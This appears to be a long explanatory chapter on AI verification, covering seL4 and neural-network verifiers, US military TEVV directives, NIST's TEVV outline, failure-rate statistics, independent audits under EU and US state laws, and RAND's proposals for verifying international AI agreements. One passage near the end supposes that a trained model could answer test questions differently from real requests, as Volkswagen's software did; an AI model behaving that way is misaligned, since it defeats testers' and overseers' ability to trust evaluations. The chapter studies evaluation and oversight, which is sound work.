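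Researchers have begun to use language models for proofs about large real programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies them to seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers already maintain machine-checked proofs about it.

In a well-documented example from the 2026 competition, one source produced both checked and unchecked output. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University entered Vibecheck, a verifier they had built over two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came a close second to α,β-CROWN. In the main part of the competition, it found 1,161 counterexamples and claimed 1,947 proofs, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers.

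The organisers ran the network on each counterexample, so a reader can rely on those 1,161 results, apart from possible rounding errors, without trusting either Vibecheck or the model that wrote most of it. The 1,947 proofs have weaker support because they came without certificates. A reader has to rely on the program's code, its good record on problems such as SoundnessBench, and the fact that none of twelve other tools contradicted it. This is a strong test result, but it does not prove that Vibecheck is correct, let alone Opus 4.8.

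A similar check can work on actions while a system runs. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes "shields", which developers derive from safety requirements written in temporal logic. A neural network proposes an action, and the shield lets it through if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one. In another arrangement, the shield acts first and offers the network only safe actions to choose from. The guarantee comes from the shield, so it holds however large or opaque the network is, but it covers only the requirements that somebody has written down precisely.

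## Testing and field trials: the TEVV tradition

To find dangers that nobody thought to include in the requirements, people have to run a system in realistic conditions and watch what it does. The United States armed forces have long tested weapons and vehicles this way. When they began to plan for machines that choose their own actions, they combined their term for this practice, "test and evaluation", with the software engineers' term "verification and validation". Verification thus became one item in a four-part programme, usually abbreviated to TEVV.

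### The origin of the acronym

In April 2011 the US Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priorities for military research, and the Department of Defense set up a council to coordinate the work. The council's leader described its plans to defence contractors that November. In *DoD Priorities for Autonomy Research and Development*, Stone (2011) named four technical challenges. The fourth was "Testing and Evaluation (T&E) and Verification and Validation (V&V)", written as two pairs. Later in the talk, Stone invited companies to work on "TEVV of Autonomous Systems" and listed two calls for research under "TEV&V". The acronym was in use by the end of 2011, but it had no fixed form.

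The abbreviation kept changing. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) still used "TEV&V" in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*. The Defense Innovation Marketplace, a Department of Defense website, puts validation before verification. TEVV seems to have begun as shorthand for two familiar activities, test and evaluation and verification and validation, without any theory of how the four words fit together.

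Test and evaluation overlap with verification and validation. Developmental testers work while engineers can still change the design, and mostly ask whether the system meets its requirements. Operational testers give the system to its intended users in realistic conditions and ask whether it helps them do their job. These are roughly the two questions Boehm used to distinguish verification from validation.

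### The directives of 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set policy for weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and for weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen. It keeps the two pairs apart. Hardware and software must go through "rigorous" verification and validation, and the whole system through "realistic" developmental and operational test and evaluation. Together with training and doctrine, these measures "will ensure" three things:

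- the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it;
- it finishes an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stops or asks a person;
- it is robust enough to minimise failures that could make it attack the wrong target or let an unauthorised person take control.

The directive also requires new checks whenever developers change a weapon after its first operational tests. They must run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether the change has damaged anything that used to work. They must also look for new operating states and for changes in how the weapon can move from one state to another.

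For example, suppose a ship's defensive gun has four states: standby, searching, tracking and firing. A 4 × 4 table records which changes of state are permitted, and in the original version the gun can start firing only from tracking. An update intended to speed it up also lets it go straight from searching to firing. Tests of each state separately might find nothing wrong, because all four still work. The danger is visible in the changed table entry, and under the directive this change may lead to new operational tests of the whole weapon.

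The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced this directive and kept the two pairs, but changed the claim about what they achieve from "will ensure" to "will provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called this a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, since no finite number of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is looking for its weaknesses. However, the new directive's section on testing still gives the purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

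The directive does not define "sufficient". It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but specifies no failure rate or number of trials. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which rules out avoiding wrong targets by never firing. The glossary does not define verification or validation.

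Under the 2023 text, a weapon could be "verified" because of its test results or because an official has confirmed that the required steps took place. Developers of weapons that contain AI must use test and evaluation "to verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements". Three senior officials must also "verify" certain facts before the armed forces can use some autonomous weapons, for instance that lawyers have completed a review. The 2012 version used "ensure" for the officials' task.

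The revision also requires the weapon's owners to monitor it in use for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those they approved.

### What the working group wanted to change

Neither directive explains how to test a machine that can respond to situations its designers did not anticipate. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015) sets out a departmental working group's plan to address this problem. The group thought full testing of autonomous systems was becoming less feasible because of the number of possible states, unpredictable environments, unexpected effects of interactions between systems, and the difficulty of communication between people and machines.

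The first reason is the number of possible routes. Suppose a self-driving military supply lorry chooses among three roads at each of 20 junctions. It has 3²⁰ possible routes, about 3.5 billion. Testers can't check each junction separately, because the lorry may record a blocked bridge and choose a different road an hour later. The lorry and other drivers also react to each other.

The armed forces had usually relied on a human operator to compensate for software that coped badly with new situations. The group pointed out that this becomes harder as machines act less predictably and lose contact with their operators for longer. It proposed five goals:

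1. Write requirements that people can test, in mathematical form where possible.
2. Collect evidence of correctness at every stage of design.
3. Record test results in a form that later testers can reuse.
4. Monitor the system as it runs, and have a simpler, certified component take over if it breaks its limits.
5. Combine all the evidence into a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

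Under this plan, most testing would take place before anyone assembled the complete system on a test range. For the supply lorry, engineers might first check the requirements for contradictions, then run its driving program through simulated journeys, then try the real vehicle on a closed road with dummies for pedestrians. Soldiers would use it on an exercise only at the end. In 1982 Adrion and colleagues had advised developers to check every stage, but this plan also requires evidence to accumulate from one stage to the next. If the lorry has already handled ordinary junctions in simulation, the testers can use their limited days on the range for the difficult ones.

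The strategy reports no results from testing any particular system this way. It quotes a 2012 finding by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, that the autonomous technologies then deployed had bypassed the formal test process because of the pressing demands of recent wars. A requirement for rigorous testing is therefore poor evidence that it took place.

The strategy's definitions of verification and validation are versions of Boehm's, though both refer only to "evidence". Its list of definitions includes trust, brittleness and certification, but not testing or evaluation.

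The working group said that TEVV results alone don't imply certification or give anyone authority to operate the system. A system may therefore be "verified" in this tradition without anyone being allowed to use it. Testers present the results to a certification board, and ultimately to the official responsible for the programme, who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Ten years later, several of the same problems remained. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists doubts about whether test data are realistic and adequate, and a lack of mature measures of how people and machines work together. It also warns that AI components whose workings testers can't inspect lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

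### From defence to NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought TEVV into civilian AI policy. NIST succeeded the National Bureau of Standards, which contributed to the 1982 definition. It had measured the performance of AI systems for many years in fields such as speech recognition, computer vision and robotics. In 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST's announcement of a later draft, notes that the 2023 framework calls for a TEVV methodology.

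The move to civilian use changed the purpose of the work. A defence programme normally has one buyer, a list of requirements and an official who decides. A company that adopts a language model may have none of these, and may not know how the supplier tested it. In 2024 NIST started ARIA, a programme for testing AI together with the people who use it, and released Dioptra, software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. But testers still had no shared vocabulary for describing such tests.

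### Evaluation as the general concept

NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposed a direction for an international standard on TEVV. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) dates its release to 29 July. NIST planned to develop it into a "zero draft", a first text that the American committee on AI standards could propose to the international bodies ISO and IEC. The outline arranges the four terms as follows, with the freight company's loading program as an illustration:

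| Term | Place in the scheme | What it determines | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | the general concept | whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria | the freight company compares three loading programs |
| Verification | an evaluation with a particular goal | whether the product meets the specification its developers worked to | the supplier checks that the two sides differ by at most 300 kg at departure |
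| Validation | an evaluation with a particular goal | whether the product meets the needs of a particular use | the company checks that lorries stay stable on its own delivery rounds |
| Testing | one method of evaluation | the value of something measurable, by a specified and repeatable procedure | an engineer runs 500 loads and records the difference in weight |

This definition is clearer than most that expert-system researchers proposed, because it separates the purpose of a check from the method. A tester who runs the program on 100 loads and compares each with the 300 kg limit is verifying the program, and so is a mathematician who proves that the same limit holds. Under this definition, it no longer matters whether the requirement is in English or in symbols.

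Verifying a model requires its specification, while validating it requires knowing who will use it and for what. NIST points out that a model's developer usually understands the model well but doesn't know what every reseller and customer will do with it, while the customer knows the use but doesn't understand the model as well as the developer does. A developer can therefore verify a model before selling it, but can't validate it for a use that nobody has described.

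Earlier sources defined the relationship between testing, verification and validation differently. In the 2015 defence strategy, testing and evaluation are a significant part of verification and validation. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed definitions from several fields and concluded that testing includes both verification and validation. NIST defines testing as one method that may be used for either. A supplier that says it has "tested" a product may therefore mean anything from a single measured procedure to a complete programme of checks.

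NIST acknowledges that some key terms have uses in AI that conflict with their uses in other fields, or even with each other. Its example is "red teaming". The term generally means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, but AI developers use it in several ways. Other inconsistencies are harmless. For example, machine-learning researchers call the examples they keep out of training "test data", but readers can easily tell this from testing as a method of evaluation.

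### What NIST thinks cannot be verified

According to the outline, "formal verification of large models is not generally achievable", which agrees with the results of the verification competitions. NIST adds that evaluations often reveal tendencies or likelihoods, and that some characteristics of systems based on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty.

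Some requirements can't be verified because nobody can turn them into criteria precise enough to check. Others can be measured, but only with some loss of meaning or precision. For example, a company could measure whether customers like an assistant by counting how often they use it again. This measure is repeatable but may miss what they dislike. Asking customers captures more of what "satisfaction" means but gives less precise results. NIST describes this as a trade-off between reliability (how consistent the results are) and validity (whether they measure the right thing).

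An evaluator can also examine too little of a system. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. The organisation would learn little about the system's security, because it would not have examined the computers and networks the model runs on.

NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are and which conditions influenced them. Because an AI system's surroundings change and some systems continue to learn, NIST also treats results as time-bound, which implies that a claim of verification needs a date.

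### Objections to the outline

NIST accepted comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by developers of advanced AI, objected that the outline paid too little attention to how hard it is to specify what a general-purpose model might do. It compared such a model with one that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Nobody can formally verify the X-ray model either, but it takes one kind of input, gives one kind of answer and can fail in ways that people understand. A general-purpose model takes almost any input, and its abilities and risks are much harder to list in advance. The Forum wanted separate guidance for such models.

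The proposal for guaranteed safe AI faces the same difficulty. This is also serious for NIST, because its definition of verification depends on a specification. Separate guidance would help evaluators decide which dangers to look for, but it would not supply the missing specification.

The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish models from systems. A developer may add filters that block a model's dangerous answers, so tests of the model alone and the finished product can give different results. The Forum wanted the standard to separate checks during development from conformity assessment, the process of determining whether a product meets a standard. It also argued that evaluators should often measure marginal risk, meaning how much an AI system adds to the danger people can already cause with other tools.

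TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, thought NIST's outline neglected deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and wanted them moved from an appendix to the main text. It suggested a simulator in which the environment learns to make an autonomous system fail while the system learns to cope. It also asked for guidance on AI agents that act through other software, and for monitoring after release.

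TechNet's most useful suggestion was that NIST's terminology should separate assurance, which checks stated requirements, from adversarial discovery, which looks for unknown flaws. NIST's definition of evaluation requires documented criteria, but someone attacking a system may not know what counts as a failure until one occurs. If an attacker finds that an assistant reveals one customer's address to another, that matters even if no specification mentioned addresses.

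Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models, objected that the outline views all evaluation through TEVV, although people evaluate AI for different reasons, such as comparing models on benchmarks. The objection is only partly fair, because NIST's own example of evaluation is an organisation that compares software vendors. But a model can come first on a benchmark without meeting anybody's requirements, so "evaluated" is a much weaker claim than "verified".

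These organisations have a stake in the result because their members or customers would have to apply the standard, but their objections about specifications and unknown flaws are still valid.

### The 2026 drafts

A year after the outline, NIST had not published the zero draft on TEVV. NIST's project page, updated on 30 July 2026, has a full draft on documentation for AI models but still only the outline for TEVV. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

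On 7 August 2026 NIST released a separate draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of AI systems. An assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. A hospital and a bank could therefore use the framework to assess the same language model with entirely different events.

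This flexibility suits general-purpose models, but readers need to know which events the organisation chose and why before they can judge what completing a TEVV-Athlon shows about a system.

NIST accepted public comments until 6 October 2026, fifteen years after Stone's talk. Its first question was how to define and use "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification".

### How much a run of successful tests supports

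The conclusions that test results can support depend on the number of trials and how the testers chose them, not on the arguments over terms. Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has passed every trial, p could still be greater than zero, because the system may have been lucky. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such luck becomes implausible, and often draw the line at 5%:

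(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 0.3%, only about one in twenty such series would contain no failure, and at higher rates fewer would. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests don't establish this.

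| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The experienced loader accepted 500 plans from the lorry program, which is fairly good evidence that they would reject fewer than 0.6% of similar plans. At that rate, a company that loads 10,000 lorries a day could still have up to 60 bad plans a day.

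Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of trials. If each trial of a self-driving lorry takes ten minutes, 3 million trials take 500,000 hours, or about 57 years of continuous driving. A hundred lorries could finish in about seven months if none failed and nobody changed the software.

A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.47%, and the testers would need about 1,580 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.3%. They also can't simply repair the fault and continue counting. Suppose the lorry fails on trial 900, the developers correct its software, and it passes the remaining 100. Only those 100 trials used the corrected version, and they support a limit of about 3%. The earlier trials may still be relevant if the correction affected nothing else, but the testers need other evidence for that.

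### When the calculation does not apply

The formula counts only what the testers recognise as a failure, so finding 1,000 lorries balanced at the depot would not show whether they were still balanced after the second stop.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Suppose the testers drive ten routes a hundred times each, and the lorry behaves identically each time it repeats a route. The 1,000 results then count as only ten independent trials, which raises the upper limit from 0.3% to 26%.

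The trials must also resemble actual use. Suppose the lorry never fails on a dry road but fails on one wet journey in 50. It could pass 1,000 trials in a desert, or even a million. If the army then moves it to a country where 30% of journeys are wet, it will fail on 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% of them, twice the limit from the 1,000 trials. The testers calculated that limit correctly, but it applies only to desert conditions.

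An enemy makes this problem worse. Suppose a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank only if the bus has a particular pattern on its roof, and one bus in a million has it. The failure rate is very low, and random trials will almost certainly miss the pattern, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every bus. Random trials alone therefore can't show that a weapon meets a directive that requires it to work against "adaptive adversaries".

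Attacks of the kind TechNet recommends are better at finding such weaknesses, but they don't measure a failure rate. If attackers cause 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, that doesn't mean the system fails in 5% of ordinary uses, because the attackers chose the cases most likely to cause trouble. If they cause none, they may not have been skilful enough to find any. Testers need both kinds of trial and should report the results separately.

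Updates are a particular problem for AI that customers use over the internet, because the supplier can replace the model without changing its name. A hospital that tested an assistant in March may be using a different one in June. Even if the supplier describes the change as minor, the hospital's trials were of the old version. For weapons, the 2023 directive requires tests of any further changes, but a repeated test finds only the kinds of damage it covers.

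Finally, a system may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution until the test ended, which allowed the cars to pass. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a trained model could also come to respond differently to test questions if they don't resemble the questions users ask.

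In that case running more trials of the same kind doesn't help, because each one measures the same unrepresentative behaviour. Testers can make the trials harder to recognise, for instance with records of real requests, though they may not know whether they have succeeded. They can also monitor the system in use, as the 2023 directive requires for weapons and as TechNet wanted for civilian AI. Monitoring can reveal that the system fails more often in use than in tests, but by then some of the failures have already affected people.

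## Verification by outside bodies

The company that builds an AI system often also tests and monitors it, choosing the tests and deciding which results to publish. People therefore also call a claim "verified" when somebody other than the developer has checked it. In this sense the word describes who did the checking, whether by a proof, a test or a brief review of the company's files.

### Independent verification and validation

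Software engineers call outside checking independent verification and validation (IV&V). A third party outside the development organisation answers the same two questions Boehm posed. Virginia Tech's policy page *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* requires it for all of the university's own computer projects that are complex and have a very high risk.

Working for a different company doesn't make somebody independent. The National Academies committee that reviewed the Shuttle's software called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V, and described it as freedom to work without interference or restraint. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide, follows the engineering standard IEEE 1012 in requiring technical, managerial and financial independence, both in reality and in how others perceive it. Suppose the freight company hires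 a firm to check the lorry program:

- **Technical independence.** The firm's engineers did not help to write the program, and they work out for themselves what could go wrong. If they simply repeat the supplier's tests at the depot, they will also miss the lorry that becomes unbalanced after its second stop.
- **Managerial independence.** The firm decides what to examine and reports directly to the freight company. The supplier can't tell it to skip the fragile goods.
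- **Financial independence.** The supplier doesn't control the firm's budget, so it can't end an awkward investigation by cutting off the money.

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is often least independent in its funding. At Virginia Tech, the development organisation pays for IV&V from the project's budget. The National Academies committee wanted managers to extend IV&V when software changes were large, deadlines critical and errors expensive, but warned that managers facing deadlines and tight budgets may reduce it instead.

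NASA reports that problems in the software of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well after both were in operation, although its best engineers had worked on the software. People with new tools and perspectives discovered problems that could have endangered a crew. This is NASA's account of the value of its own independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme. It gives no count of faults, and the original engineers might have found some of the same problems with the new tools. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, called the lack of independence "a recipe for failure". They were writing about computer simulation, where few people seemed to use IV&V or worry about its absence.

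### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, whose failures could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers must show that these systems comply through one of two kinds of conformity assessment. In one, a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a member state, assesses the system. In the other, called internal control, developers assess their own systems, so a system can pass without any outsider examining it.

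The Act's requirements are general. It asks for "representative" data and human oversight, for instance, without explaining exactly how an assessor should check for them. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, propose specific checks for each requirement and sort them by type and by target. The type is either a control, which concerns procedures and records, or a test, which measures how something behaves. The target is the data, the model, the developer's processes or the final product. For a program that ranks job applicants, the scheme might produce these checks:

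| Target | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do records show where the past applications came from? | Does any group of applicants hardly appear in the data? |
| Model | Has the developer documented how it trained the model? | Of 100 applicants whom the model rates 70% likely to be suitable, are about 70 suitable? |
| Processes | Is a named manager responsible for complaints? | If somebody introduces a fault on purpose, do the staff notice? |
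| Final product | Can a recruiter overrule the ranking? | Do recruiters notice when the ranking is wrong? |

Buscemi and colleagues call all such checks verification. They list 14 methods for two of the Act's requirements, human oversight and technical robustness. Nine are controls and five are tests. Only one of the 14 targets the model itself, by reviewing whether its stated confidence matches its performance. In three of the five tests, the assessor finds out whether somebody has already tested the system, for example by attacking it, and could do so by reading a report without running the system.

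A positive assessment indicates that the assessor, who may be the developer, found enough evidence that the system met the Act's requirements as the assessor interpreted them, and other assessors may interpret them differently. European standards bodies were still writing the harmonised standards when Buscemi and colleagues published their proposal. Once the standards exist, the law will presume that a developer who follows them has met the requirements they cover. The proposal has no legal force, and Buscemi and colleagues describe it as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

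### The laws of California and Illinois

In 2026 California passed two laws about people who check AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) give their texts. Illinois passed a law the same year that requires such a check, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the check | "covered AI audit" | "covered AI audit" | "independent audit of compliance" |
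| Who does it | AI auditors, some of whom the state designates as "independent verification organizations" | registered AI auditors | a third party with experience of frontier model safety |
| What they check | internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | the same | whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks |
| Does the law require developers to have it? | no | no | yes, every year, if they are large enough |
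| Main date | criteria for designation by 1 January 2028 | compulsory registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 | first audits from 1 January 2028 |

None of the three defines "verification". SB 813 comes closest, defining an independent verification organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. This definition uses the terms verification, audit and assessment without explaining how they differ. The law uses the verb "verify" only once, for the agency's check that an organisation's application is accurate. When Senator McNerney's office announced the signing of his bill, it used a fourth term, describing the law as establishing "independent, third-party evaluations".

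CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that under an early draft of the bill, private bodies would have certified AI models as safe and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court, and the state doesn't endorse a model by designating the organisation that examined it.

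The Illinois audit applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the earlier California and New York laws on large developers don't require such an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $1 million for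 a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum is less than 0.6% of any covered company's annual revenue.

### A compliant developer and an unproved model

The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, but the Illinois law leaves the developer to choose them. Suppose a company's framework contains these rules:

1. Before releasing a model, staff ask it 200 questions about making biological weapons.
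2. If it gives useful help with more than ten, they add a filter and repeat the test.
3. A senior manager reviews the results and signs the release.

The new model helps with six of the questions, the manager signs, and the company releases the model. A year later, the auditor reads the framework, finds the 200 answers in the company's records, confirms the count, and sees the signature. If the company has also met its other duties, the auditor can correctly report that it has substantially complied. People may then say that an independent body has verified the company's safety practices.

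The model gave useful help with six of the 200 questions about biological weapons in the company's test. No one has proved how it will behave on other questions, and it may help with the next one. The claim that it helps with fewer than one question in twenty depends on the questions the company picked. The auditor did not have to decide whether these were the right questions or whether ten useful answers was a sensible limit.

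The company could also change the limit. If the model had helped with 15 questions, the company could have raised the limit to 20 before the release, then published the new framework and a justification within 30 days, as the law requires. The auditor would again find that the company had followed its framework. The law would let readers see the change and object to it, but the audit would not prevent it.

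Conversely, a developer might have a formal proof that its model never sends a payment without the user's approval and still fail the audit because the developer never published its framework.

### International agreements on AI

Two governments that agree to limit dangerous AI will each want to check whether the other is keeping the agreement. Arms-control negotiators call this checking verification. It covers the conduct of a state, or of the companies the state is responsible for. A state can comply fully even if its AI systems have many faults, as long as the agreement doesn't forbid those faults.

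Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider how this could work for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Inspectors would have to establish two things: that the uses of chips which a state declares are accurate and permitted, and that there are no undeclared ones, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

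| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips keep a log of their activity | unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | unsolved technical problems |
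| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | governments gather information themselves | other countries can't easily check it |

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which could do 1,000,000 chip-days of work over 100 days. The government declares one training run of 600,000 chip-days and states that the chips were otherwise idle. Inspectors repeat random parts of that run on a computer they trust and get the same results, so the declared run appears to be genuine. But the power meters indicate about 900,000 chip-days. The other 300,000 could be a second, secret run. If the estimate from the meters may be wrong by 5%, a smaller violation of up to 45,000 chip-days, equivalent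 to using 4,500 chips for ten days, could go unnoticed.

Combining several layers can reduce this risk. If each of the six had a 30% chance of missing a given violation, and they failed independently, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some might fail together. Staff who are loyal enough not to report a violation may also be willing to lie about it in an interview. If those two layers always failed together, the chance would rise to 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

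These layers are mostly proposals. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their results would be less certain.

If the layers worked, a positive finding would show that a state had followed the agreed technical rules, but not that they were the right rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must score below a certain level on a test of risk. Inspectors might confirm the score beyond doubt, but somebody else has to establish that models scoring below that level are safe enough.

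### Access, payment and standards

The main argument for outside checks is that developers have reasons to be lenient with themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that competition gives even well-meaning companies an incentive to neglect risks that fall mostly on others. They cite reports that leading AI companies had rushed products and spent less on safety than they promised. Outsiders may also notice a mistake that everyone in the company makes. But these advantages depend on what the outsiders can see, who pays them and what standard they apply.

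Developers don't want to reveal trade secrets, and a stolen model could be dangerous. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but lets the company make them read everything on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Under those restrictions, auditors can't recheck the evidence after they leave. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This is a sensible response to limited access, because readers can then discount the result. However, the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone but the company. Illinois requires the company to publish its audit report with redactions.

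Under the Illinois law the developer also chooses and pays its auditor. All three state laws include rules meant to limit the influence this gives the developer. In Illinois the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. SB 813 sets a similar condition for verification organisations. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law has no waiting period.

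These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but auditors still have an interest in being rehired, since a company that dislikes a strict report can choose another auditor the next year. A state agency could assign auditors and collect their fees from developers, which would give auditors more of the financial independence that IV&V requires, but none of the three laws provides for this.

The lack of mature standards is harder to fix by law. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AB 1405 requires recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Accountants have such standards for checking a company's books and internal controls, but not for deciding how many questions about biological weapons are enough to test an AI model. Buscemi and colleagues expect practice to improve as regulators and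 assessors learn from completed assessments. That is a reasonable argument for starting before the standards are ready, but the learning will take time. The first Illinois audits may begin on the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria for verification organisations. Two early auditors could both follow the law, yet apply different standards to the same records and reach opposite conclusions.
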